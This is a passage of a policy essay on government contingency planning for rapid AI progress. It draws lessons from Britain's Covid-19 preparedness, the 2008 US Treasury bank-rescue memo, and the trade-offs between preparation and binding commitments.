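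Britain also had a pandemic plan before Covid-19, but it dated from 2011 and concentrated on influenza. A large exercise in 2016, which also assumed influenza, showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government did not act on many of its lessons. The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had virtually abandoned its strategy once Covid-19 arrived. Yet in October 2019 an international index of health security had ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind only the United States.

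Toner and colleagues list "break-glass plans" for rapid AI progress among the measures that governments are unlikely to regret. The US Treasury's planning for a financial crisis in 2008 is a mixed example. In April of that year, Treasury officials wrote a memo called "Break the Glass" on how to rescue the banking system. Their main idea was to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, with buying shares in the banks as an alternative. The memo did not prevent the investment bank Lehman Brothers from collapsing that September, and the Treasury still lacked the legal authority to carry out the plan. The House of Representatives rejected the necessary law on 29 September, and Congress passed it only on 3 October. Later that month the Treasury turned to the alternative and began buying shares in banks.

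The Treasury's experience supports the claim that planning can be useful even if nobody follows the plan exactly, because officials had already thought through the option they eventually chose. It also shows how much time a government can lose if it has a plan but no power to carry it out.

Three cases cannot show how often contingency plans succeed. South Korea also had recent experience of a similar disease and a public that accepted intrusive contact tracing, so planning explains only part of its success. Planners for an intelligence explosion would be in a worse position than any of these governments, because pandemics and banking crises have happened many times and an intelligence explosion has never happened. This makes them more likely to repeat Britain's mistake of preparing for the wrong event. They can reduce that risk by putting less effort into detailed scripts and more into things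 that are useful in many scenarios, such as expert staff, access to information and legal powers with clear limits.

### How preparation can go wrong

Plans go out of date sooner when progress speeds up. If a government reviews its plan once a year and AI advances at ten times the earlier pace, the plan can fall behind by what used to be ten years of progress. Reviewing the plan whenever a company's models improve by a set amount would be safer. OpenAI similarly argues that governments should agree on safeguards now and strengthen them repeatedly as capabilities change. But each review takes time from the few officials who understand the subject.

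A plan can also create false comfort. Britain ranked high for preparedness before Covid-19 but proved unprepared, so preparedness should not be judged by documents. The ten practices of October 2026 are voluntary, and one of the agencies that wrote them has a very small budget, so their existence does not show that the government could manage a serious incident. Officials would learn more from unannounced drills that they might fail, provided somebody is required to fix the faults. Britain's 2016 exercise found serious problems, but the country was still unprepared more than three years later.

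Preparing a response may make a government more likely to use it than the evidence warrants, because a tool that exists is easier to use. In the earlier example, preparing cost 2 units, saved 50 if the danger was real, and was worthwhile if the danger was more than 4 per cent likely. Suppose that having a plan for a halt also creates a 10 per cent chance that the government orders one when there is no danger, at a cost of 40 units. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the danger is more than 11 per cent likely. If the plan is for a waiting period that costs 1 unit, the figure stays close to 4 per cent because a needless response does little harm. Preparing mild measures is therefore fairly safe, but a government that prepares for a halt needs stronger evidence and firmer limits on who can order one.

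People who want binding rules have the opposite worry, that preparation will replace the commitments they think necessary. A company can support more research, drills and dialogue for years without giving anything up. Preparation also changes companies' incentives much less than a binding rule does. In the earlier example of a government that needed twelve months to respond, only a commitment saved the four months of negotiation.

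Some agreements also become harder to reach if governments wait. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets superintelligent AI first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to make such a promise.

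However, preparation does not have to crowd out commitment, since a commitment is worth little if nobody can check it. A legislature could guard against endless preparation by setting a date for deciding whether to adopt a binding rule, and by requiring an explanation if it decides not to. It would then have to decide even without a crisis.
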